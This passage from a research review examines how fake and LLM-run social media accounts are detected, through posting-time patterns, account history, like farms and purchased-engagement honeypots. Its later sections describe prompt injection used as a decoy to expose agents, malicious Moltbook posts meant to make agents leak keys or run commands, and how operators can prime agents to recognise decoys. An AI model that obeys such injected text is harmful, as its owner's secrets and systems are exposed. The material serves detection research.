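Gaps between posts can be uneven without human prompting. An agent that publishes two posts each time it wakes has gaps that alternate between a minute or so and four hours, which gives a value of about 1. A security breach also took the site offline for about 44 hours. If the calculation counted the outage as a gap, an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours for all fourteen days would score 1.02 and appear human-prompted. Agents in the scheduled group posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but a four-hour minimum allows only six wake-ups a day, so many of them can't have been following the four-hour cycle.

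Li used the outage to check the classification, because it had cancelled every agent's login and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li concludes that human-operated agents came back first. But Li also found that the share of scheduled agents rose from 9.2% around the time of the breach to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and attributes this to scheduled agents resuming before human operators did, which contradicts the first explanation. Since every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, the order of return may mostly reflect how closely the owners were monitoring their agents. Promotional wording and the owners' Twitter profiles had no significant association with timing, and Li acknowledges having no agents whose mode of operation was known in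 advance.

### Bursts across several accounts

The evidence is better for a group of four Moltbook accounts that together wrote 32.4% of the comments Li analysed. At least two of them commented on each of 877 posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments. Nearly all of their activity took place on 5 February 2026. Li infers that a script was working through the posts with one account after another.

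These four accounts wrote more varied comments than the rest of the site. The average embedding similarity between comments by the same account was 0.157 for the four and 0.258 for other commenters. Li suggests that the operator used a range of prompts. A detector that looked only for repeated text would have ranked the four as less suspicious than an ordinary agent.

The coefficient of variation would probably not have exposed them either. Suppose a script posts 101 times at three-second intervals, stops for three days and then posts again. The one long gap raises the coefficient to about 10, far into the range that Li associates with human prompting. Individual gaps are more informative in such a case. Another account wrote 8,337 comments in about ten hours with a median gap of 2.2 seconds, so more than half of its gaps were too short for a person to read a post and type a reply. Lewis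 (2026), in *Autoreflection*, similarly concludes that the machine signatures of three agents in a Moltbook dataset with sub-second timestamps rule out a human puppeteer.

Accounts can easily abandon these patterns. The four accounts' share of comments fell from 32.1% to 0.5% after 5 February. Before they stopped, they switched from posting comments 12 seconds apart to posting them in near-simultaneous batches, so a rule written to catch the 12-second pattern would have worked for one day.

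### Why Moltbook gives no catch rate

Moltbook shows that software on a schedule can leave a visible trace. It does not show how many covert accounts a platform would catch by looking for that trace, because the site's accounts are openly artificial and their owners had no reason to hide the schedule. The site also has no population of ordinary human accounts on which to measure false alarms. On Facebook or X, an honest shop that queues its posts for nine every morning would also have a very low coefficient of variation.

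A covert operator can hide an automated account's regular schedule with a line or two of code that draws each gap between posts at random, or with a list of posting times copied from a real user. Li argues that the trace is hard to fake because keeping up four-hour gaps by hand takes more effort than automation saves, but this applies to a person pretending to be a scheduled agent, not to an operator hiding one. Accounts working together can also spread out their posts, which reduced the synchrony detector on Telegram to chance performance.

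Some operators on real platforms don't take this trouble. Romanyshyn, Mikhalkov and colleagues (2026), in *Фабрика суспільної думки* ("The factory of public opinion"), analysed 94 million comments on 116 Ukrainian YouTube channels for the news site Texty.org.ua. They identified about 42,000 accounts, roughly 1% of all commenters, as bots. These accounts had written over eight million comments since the start of the full-scale war, or about 190 each, compared with about 20 each for other commenters. They tended to be among the first to comment under a video, moved quickly from channel to channel and repeated themselves. Of these accounts, 68% had posted at least one comment that echoed Russian propaganda, while others praised a channel or mocked the Russian army.

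The count of 42,000 includes only accounts that behaved in these ways, so it leaves out any bots that behaved differently. The journalists accept that behaviour may not reveal every bot. Some devoted viewers also comment early and often. Moving quickly between channels is probably the hardest of these habits to explain in a real viewer.

### Account history

An operator can change an account's posting times in an afternoon but cannot change the date on which it joined. Katyal tested how much of bot detection could rest on this kind of information, using the 2,432 hand-labelled Twitter accounts whose text features turned out to be easy to disguise. Twelve features described the text of the account's biography and of one post. Another 24 described the account itself:

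- its age, and how many posts, follows, followers and likes it had gained per day
- how many accounts it followed and how many followed it
- how much of its profile it had filled in, and whether Twitter had verified it
- the length, digits and randomness of its name
- the ratio of its posts to its likes

A random forest had an AUC of 0.977 using only the 24 account features, 0.830 using only the twelve text features, and 0.981 using all 36. The table gives the errors on a separate test of 730 accounts, and its last column adjusts them for a population in which 5% of accounts are bots.

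| Features | Bots found | Humans flagged | Precision at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 68% | 13.0% | 22% |
| Account | 88% | 3.4% | 58% |
| Both | 90% | 2.2% | 69% |

Katyal describes the account features alone as statistically indistinguishable from the combination, but the study's significance test found a small difference (p = 0.008). The AUC gap is only 0.004, but at a realistic base rate it could mean a difference of eleven percentage points in precision. This estimate is rough because it rests on 14 false alarms in one case and nine in the other.

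The text features covered only a biography and a single post, while the account features summarised years of activity. The detectors of machine-written text that reached an AUC of 0.97 or more on fox8 had at least 20 messages per account. Katyal's comparison therefore shows that account history is more informative than one post, but not that it is more informative than a timeline.

The human accounts are a bigger problem. Twitter had verified 46% of them and 1% of the bots, at a time when it gave the badge mainly to well-known people. Averaged on Katyal's logarithmic scale, the humans had about 9,800 followers and the bots about 175. A classifier could do very well on this data by recognising prominent people. Leaving out the badge would not solve this. When Katyal removed all the profile-completeness features, including verification, the AUC fell by only 0.001, presumably because prominent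 people also have old accounts and many followers. The test lacks ordinary people with a few hundred followers and an account two or three years old, who would make up much of the population on a real platform.

Katyal found that rewriting the bots' posts did not affect the account features. This was inevitable because none of those features depends on a post's text. The rewriting followed simple rules, and the data dates from 2017 and 2018, before operators had language models that could write convincing posts. A language model could change an account's history as well as its text. An account with well-written posts may attract followers, as the Iranian agent network did, and follower count is one of the account features.

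### Aged and stolen accounts

Katyal acknowledges that an operator can defeat these features by buying old accounts, stealing genuine ones or patiently building up new ones. Some operators already use old accounts. The average human account in Katyal's data was 6.6 years old and the average bot 3.9 years, but most of the fox8 accounts were more than seven years old. Judged by age alone, most of them would have looked human.

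Accounts in a network can still share a history. In May 2026, the pro-government Georgian channel Imedi TV published a Facebook post that placed Bidzina Ivanishvili, founder of the ruling party Georgian Dream, beside leaders of the independence movement. Early reactions were mostly hostile, and then the number of likes jumped. The International Society for Fair Elections and Democracy (ISFED), a Georgian monitoring group, examined the likes and reported in *More Than 1500 Fake Facebook Accounts Supporting Bidzina Ivanishvili* (2026) that 1,551 came from fake accounts.

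Of those accounts, 590 joined in 2024, mostly before that year's parliamentary election, so they were about two years old when they liked the post. A rule that flags new accounts would have missed them. But 99 of them joined on a single day in January 2024, and 250 joined during five days in April. If all 1,551 accounts had joined at an even rate since the start of 2022, about five would have joined in any five-day period.

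A shared creation date is harder to hide than a recent one, because waiting doesn't remove it. To avoid this, an operator would have to open the accounts a few at a time or buy them from many sellers, and both are slower. The clue works only for groups of accounts. ISFED also gives no rule for separating the fake accounts from real supporters who liked the same post, so it may have used creation dates to select the accounts as well as to describe them. By 22 July, 13 days after ISFED published its findings, 1,343 of the accounts had been deleted or deactivated (ISFED, 2026). This supports the finding, although Meta may have been relying on ISFED's list.

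Katyal suggests detecting stolen accounts by looking for a sudden change in behaviour, such as six years of posts about a hobby followed by six weeks of political messages. Katyal did not test this. It could flag real people whose interests change, especially around elections, and it could miss a language model that has read the old posts and continues the hobby alongside the politics.

### Combining text with behaviour

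If each signal is weak in a different way, a detector that combines them should do better than any one alone. TRACE-Bot, by Wang and colleagues, combines profile data, the order of an account's activity and machine-text scores. It was about 98% accurate on fox8 and on the simulated BotSim-24 accounts, compared with about 50% for guessing. To test whether combining the signals helps, Wang and colleagues removed each kind of data in turn and measured the accuracy again.

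| Data used | fox8 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Profile and activity order | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Profile and text scores | 97.4% | 94.2% |
| Activity order and text scores | 92.8% | 78.3% |
| Activity order only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Text scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

The profile alone did as well as the whole system on fox8 and slightly better on BotSim-24. The differences among the best rows are tiny. The fox8 test had about 456 accounts, so a gap of half a percentage point is about two accounts. These results don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the full combination is essential.

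The row without the profile best shows whether combining text with behaviour helps. On fox8 the combination was right 92.8% of the time, compared with 88.2% for activity order and 82.2% for text. On BotSim-24 it was no better than text alone, because the order of the bots' activity was almost no help in identifying them. The simulation had given its bots realistic posting statistics, which an operator could also do. TRACE-Bot did not test the gaps between posts, because its activity record keeps the order of actions but not their times.

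The profile result may reflect the two datasets more than bots in general. The profile data includes the name and biography, which a language model reads, as well as creation date, follower counts and settings. One operator probably made all the bots in fox8, many of them devoted to cryptocurrency. Wang and colleagues' example is an account called "BTC Hope", whose biography is full of crypto hashtags. A program can learn to recognise such a template and still fail on a different botnet. Creation dates and settings could also separate bots from humans just because the human data is older, as in fox8, or because only the bots are simulated, as in BotSim-24.

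A fair test would train TRACE-Bot on one botnet and test it on another, with human accounts from the same months. Until then, its results are modest evidence for combining signals, but no evidence that profile data alone would detect unfamiliar fake accounts.

### Why paid accounts converge

All the accounts that fill an order for likes must like the client's page, even if their profiles are old and they post at irregular times. Likes contain no text, so better writing cannot disguise them.

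The operator can only bury the like among others. Cover likes make each account's list look ordinary, which is how the BoostLikes accounts escaped co-clustering. The operator can also use each account less often. If a farm picks accounts at random for each order, the number of clients that two of its accounts have in common is on average

shared clients = number of orders × (accounts per order / accounts in the farm)²

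If a farm fills 20 orders of a thousand likes with 5,000 accounts, each account serves four clients, and two accounts have 0.8 clients in common on average. Many pairs will share two or three, which is unusual for strangers if the pages are obscure. With 50,000 accounts, the average falls to 0.008 and almost no pairs overlap. But the farm then needs ten times as many accounts to earn the same money, and accounts, unlike posts, are still expensive.

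In October 2026 the fact-checking group Myth Detector identified 445 fake Facebook accounts that co-ordinated their likes on posts by Georgian officials, according to JAMnews' *Six-fingered ‘trolls’ working for Georgia’s authorities* (2026). JAMnews' *230 fake social media accounts created to create illusion of support* (2026) describes an August campaign that followed the same pattern, with likes concentrated on posts repeating the ruling party's claims about a "deep state" and a "party of global war". An image detector rated all 230 profile photos as more than 90% likely to be AI-generated, and most of the profiles listed a move to a Georgian city between 20 and 24 July 2026. In April, JAMnews (2026) had reported on 75 fake profiles promoting the government's side in a dispute about drugs for a muscle-wasting disease.

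None of these reports establishes that a language model ran the accounts, and the AI use they describe is mostly in the photographs. They are useful here because the operators took care to vary the accounts' faces, jobs and ages, but the accounts were still active on the same posts.

Liking the same officials' posts does not prove that accounts are fake, because a government's real supporters like those posts too, and so may public employees who feel they have to. A shared target that is popular therefore only narrows the search, and an investigator needs a second trait that supporters would not have in common, such as matching creation dates or moving dates. The case is stronger when the same accounts also share an unrelated target, which support for a politician would not obviously explain. ISFED found that more than 300 of the accounts it studied followed a page called "AI Consulting Space",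 and that some of the accounts also promoted companies and posted fake reviews.

A shared target does not identify the buyer, because anyone can order likes for someone else's page, to flatter a patron or to get a rival into trouble. So a platform that punishes the page could punish a victim.

Accounts also converge less on shared targets when they are promoting an opinion. A persona account can argue for a policy under hundreds of different posts, and its partners can do the same under others. The Zurich researchers' comments on r/changemyview answered many different people and promoted no page or link. The accounts in an operation like that share a message but no single target, so finding them depends on comparing the meaning of their posts, which is error-prone.

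## Honeypots for accounts run by language models

A honeypot label records that an account delivered engagement a researcher had paid for. The label doesn't depend on how the account writes, so buying engagement should produce labelled accounts even if a language model writes all their posts.

### A round of purchases in 2025

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research body in Riga, has been buying fake engagement since 2019 to test how well platforms remove it. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, which ran from September to November 2025. The researchers published 126 decoy posts from 28 accounts, four on each of seven platforms, and paid ten sellers for followers, likes, views, shares and comments. The sellers delivered 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025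 shares. The researchers counted 30,011 different accounts behind this engagement, about seven times as many as the like farms supplied in 2014.

They give the cost as €252, but they give the same total for a separate test with advertisements, whose two parts (€130 and €121) add up to almost exactly that amount, so the price of the main purchase is uncertain. Their cryptocurrency payments to the ten sellers came to about $230. By either figure, a labelled account cost about one cent, compared with about 14 cents in 2014.

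With ten sellers, a researcher could also train a classifier on the accounts of nine and test it on those of the tenth, a check missing from the like-farm study. The test would be fair only if the sellers used different accounts, and two of the farms in 2014 shared some of theirs.

The centre checked the accounts five weeks after the purchase and the engagement after four weeks.

| Platform | Accounts removed | Engagement still visible |
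|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

The study's table and text are inconsistent about TikTok. The account figures average 50.4% across platforms, up from 13% in 2024. Each platform counts equally, so 50.4% is not the share of the 30,011 accounts that disappeared.

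The two columns measure different things. VKontakte, a Russian network, deleted nearly all the accounts but left most of their engagement in place, while TikTok removed some engagement and kept almost all the accounts. Facebook's 39% is far above the roughly 2% of farm accounts it terminated within a month in 2014. Facebook may have become better at finding such accounts, or sellers may now use accounts that are easier to find.

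Because X removes fake accounts quickly, researchers need to collect their timelines early. The like-farm researchers waited about 17 months and still found most of their accounts. On X in 2025, a researcher who waited five weeks would have found 18% of the accounts sold there, the ones X had failed to recognise. That sample would help improve on X's own detector but would misrepresent the accounts that sellers supply.

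### Who wrote the comments

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues do not say whether a language model wrote any of the 17,553 comments. The AI-generated text in their experiment was in their own decoy posts. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote some of these posts, and commercial software published them without human involvement.

The researchers bought the same engagement for AI-generated posts as for posts written by people. It arrived faster on the AI-generated posts on X and Instagram, and faster on the human-written ones on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte. The researchers suggest that the last three platforms are better at hindering AI-generated manipulation. However, with an average of about nine posts of each kind per platform, chance could easily produce this pattern. The comparison also covers only the posts that received engagement, not how the accounts supplying it write.

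In the same publication, Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, describes a newer kind of account that uses AI to write comments suited to the conversation and places them under posts by journalists and influencers. In one example, Cyabra examined 3,622 profiles discussing the Russian drones that entered Polish airspace in September 2025 and judged 22% of them inauthentic. Cyabra found these profiles through its own monitoring, and its software and analysts decided which were fake. The study's evidence about language models therefore concerns different accounts from its purchased labels.

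Bought comments could help settle the question, because each has a date and a known seller. A researcher could pool the comments by seller and run a detector of machine-written text on each pool, which would work better than judging short comments one at a time. Comments the centre bought before late 2022 predate ChatGPT, so if it kept the texts, they might provide a baseline of bought comments that almost certainly did not come from a chatbot. A jump in the detector's scores in a later year would suggest when the sellers changed their methods.

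### A notice that an agent can read

The 2014 honeypot pages had a description asking visitors not to like them. This request separates fake accounts from real people only if the people read it and the fake accounts don't. A script that is given a page's address and sends a like doesn't need to read the description. A language model agent may read it before deciding what to do, and would then see a request not to give the like that the researcher paid for.

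An agent might follow its operator's order anyway, and there seems to be no measurement of how often agents decline. The effect could be large. Suppose a seller assigns 1,000 accounts to an order, 800 run by scripts and 200 by agents, and half of the agents decline. The page receives 900 likes, and 11% of them come from agents instead of 20%. If the seller makes up the shortfall from the same mixture of accounts, the share stays at 11%. An estimate of the seller's share of LLM-operated accounts based on this page would be about half the true figure. The agents that declined would probably be the ones that read most carefully, so the training data would lack the accounts that are hardest to detect.

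Leaving out the notice would avoid this. The notice probably had little effect on the pages that the farms promoted, because hardly anyone would have come across an empty page without promotion. It matters more for pages promoted with ads, because the platform shows ads to real people. A researcher who drops the notice could set up an identical page without promotion and use its likes to estimate how many arrive unpaid.

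A researcher could also test the notice by ordering the same number of likes from one seller for several pairs of pages, with the notice on one page of each pair. If the pages with the notice consistently attracted fewer accounts with signs of machine-written timelines, some of the seller's accounts were probably reading the notice. Several pairs are necessary because a seller may use different batches of accounts for different orders.

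An agent could also learn to recognise the empty page. Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) review the signs that reveal decoys in computer security. Common signs include default settings and a lack of the files and applications that a machine in use would contain. One team they cite wrote 20 rules for recognising the standard responses of freely available decoy software and found more than 19,000 decoys online. Thirteen empty Facebook pages with the same name and the same sentence would be at least as easy to recognise.

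A language model can easily fill a decoy page with plausible posts. But a page that looks worth following may attract real people, which makes it less reliable to label its visitors as fake. The 2014 pages were empty, so they were easy to recognise as decoys, but their emptiness was also a reason to trust the labels.

### Text meant only for a model

An account's response to the text on a page can help show whether a language model runs it. The technique comes from computer security, where a honeypot is a decoy computer that no legitimate user has reason to visit. Since late 2024, researchers have put text in these decoys meant to make a language model follow new instructions instead of its operator's. This is called prompt injection, and criminals use it too.

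Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, built one of the first such decoys for Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Their servers appeared vulnerable to remote login. The login message and the output of common commands contained a request for a language model to run a command that no ordinary attacker would use. A conventional script would ignore the request. A person might comply out of curiosity but would need time to read and type, so the researchers also used response time to identify agents. Their own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds.

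In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight passed the first test and counted as possible agents. In at least one of the eight, the gaps between commands often exceeded ten seconds, and the researchers think a person was typing. A false-positive rate of one in a million would have produced about eight detections even without any agents, so the count is reliable only if scripts and curious people almost never pass the first test.

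The speed test would not work on social media, where an operator can delay each reply by any amount. People may also play along with such a request as a joke. Even a genuine response shows only that a model read the text, not that the account is inauthentic. A lack of response is even less informative, because the account could be run by a person, a script or a well-defended agent.

There seems to be no published test of such text on social media accounts as of early December 2026. Reworr and Volkov mentioned social media only as a place to extend their work. The closest evidence comes from ordinary websites. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two further databases and found 15,387 texts that gave instructions to language models. Of these, 3,096 were meant to expose AI bots, most by asking any AI that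 read the page to include a particular word or phrase in its answer. The researchers labelled another 151 texts, on 59 pages, as concerning social media bots, but classed these with texts meant to protect content from reuse.

They then gave pages containing such texts to 13 models and asked for summaries. Smaller models that received the page as plain text complied up to 8% of the time. When the models received the page with its structure intact, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Replying to a post is a different task from summarising a page, so accounts could comply more or less often.

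Repeating the test would help less than if each response were independent, because a model that ignores one such text will probably ignore the next. With independent responses, 20 texts would expose 81% of agents that comply with each text 8% of the time, and 18% of agents that comply 1% of the time.

Social media also offers fewer places to hide the text. About 70% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display. Someone who posts on Facebook or X has little control over the page's code, so they would mostly have to put the instruction where people, including the operator, can see it. The wording is also easy to filter, since 54 templates accounted for 95% of the texts.

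### Agents that resist or recognise decoys

Operators have reasons to defend their agents against such text even if no researcher is using it. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) classified 228,684 posts on Moltbook, the site for AI agents, and found that 3,378 (1.5%) were malicious. Some were written to collect passwords and keys or to make agents run commands. 10a Labs did not test how many agents obeyed, but an agent that follows instructions in other people's posts is a risk to its owner.

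*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly train models, and build the software around them, to resist injected instructions. Some agents can also recognise decoys. The paper cites a hacking agent that correctly identified freely available honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed the telltale signs, compared with 19% without the list. An operator who knows the signs can therefore add them to an agent's prompt in a few lines.

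Their own method uses a decoy service that holds something the attacker wants, such as passwords, and requires a written document before releasing it. This doesn't depend on the agent obeying an injected instruction. The service may also ask for the name of the model. A program uses the stated name if it passes some checks, and otherwise compares the writing with samples from known models. The combined method identified the right model among 15 candidates about 90% of the time. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the stated names became unreliable, but the writing still helped to identify the models.

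Something similar might be possible on social media, because bought comments contain text to analyse. The record of payment would show that the engagement was inauthentic, and the text might show which model wrote it. But comments are much shorter than documents, and many bought ones may be only a few stock words. The method can also only choose from a fixed list of models, so it would need samples from every model that a seller might use. It would not work on bought likes, which contain no text.

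### Operators who sell no engagement

Bought decoys miss operators who take no outside work, such as those who ran fox8 and the state-backed agent networks.

Researchers' own rules narrow the sample further. The NATO centre rightly buys engagement only for non-political posts, since paying for political manipulation would add to the problem. But the service that Anthropic found using Claude, the clearest known case of a business selling accounts run by language models, sold political personas. A researcher who follows the centre's rule could not place a typical order with it.

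Decoys in computer security have a similar bias. Bridges and colleagues call the result a "data desert", because most public honeypots record large volumes of crude, automated attacks. They also report that people in the field believe attackers try known, low-value methods first and save valuable ones for targets they trust to be real. An engagement seller could likewise give a new customer with a small order its worst accounts and keep those with long histories for regular clients. The three burst farms may accurately represent what a stranger could buy for $60 to $100 but not the whole trade.

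A real page with an audience can attract operators that a paid decoy misses. *Manufactured debate* (Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint investigation by European public broadcasters of at least 17.5 million comments on their own Instagram and Facebook accounts between April 2025 and March 2026. The broadcasters found hate speech from bots, political campaigns and commercial spam, and Iran was the subject with the most coordinated inauthentic activity. The operators came without being paid because they wanted to reach the broadcasters' readers.

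Many genuine commenters presumably did the same, so a comment on a broadcaster's page is not evidence that the account is fake. The investigators had to identify the inauthentic accounts by other means, which have their own errors. The centre's test with advertisements had a milder form of this problem. Instagram posts promoted with ads received on average 340% of the comments that the researchers had ordered. The sellers may have delivered too many, but some of the extra comments could have come from people who saw the ad.

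### How labels age

What a classifier learns from an account that delivered a paid like in 2025 may soon be out of date, even though the record of the paid like stays accurate. Lee and colleagues saw this with spammers in 2010, and language models could speed it up, since an operator can change the style of every account by switching to a new model. In a policy report on detecting AI-run cyberattacks, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect the recognisable traces of such attacks to be harder to establish and shorter-lived than those of conventional attacks. Their forecast is about hacking, but it rests on agents' ability to vary their behaviour, which a social media operator can also use.

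Researchers would have to repeat their purchases and record the date and seller of each account. This is affordable at about a cent per account, and they could use the new accounts to test how well last year's classifier still works before anyone relies on it. Collecting the timelines would probably take more effort than buying the accounts.

### Payment, consent and access

Researchers who buy engagement pay the people they want to stop. The sums were small in 2014 and smaller in 2025. Ikram and colleagues report that the ethics committee of University College London and the legal team of the Australian research body Data61 approved the 2014 work. But the researchers in 2025 knew little about whom they were paying. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit could reliably trace only four of the ten transfers. One of the four went to a seller, probably based in Russia, that had received about $265,000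 in roughly two years. The unit's analysts noted that a cryptocurrency exchange serving such a seller might be breaching EU sanctions.

Neither design can ask the accounts for consent, because asking would reveal the decoy. Going without consent is easier to justify for a script than for a person whose account somebody has stolen. An honest user's assistant might also read text aimed at models. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions on the web that would delete databases or files if a model obeyed them. Researchers should limit a decoy's instructions to requesting a harmless word.

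Platforms also limit what outsiders can collect. Facebook blocked the accounts that the like-farm researchers used to gather timelines in 2015. According to Menczer (2026), in *Swarms of AI bots are threatening democracy*, X has since ended free academic access to its data. Menczer's group had found fox8 before that happened. Platforms can also remove decoys. Two months after the 2025 test began, Bluesky had removed all of the centre's accounts there and X had removed two of four, citing inauthentic behaviour. The accounts were inauthentic, so the platforms were enforcing their own rules correctly.

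Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data for studying systemic risks, and lets vetted researchers apply for data that is not public. It does not give researchers a right to open fake accounts or buy likes. It could make it easier to collect timelines once a purchase has produced a list of accounts, but only if access comes quickly, because most of the accounts on the 2025 list from X were gone within five weeks.
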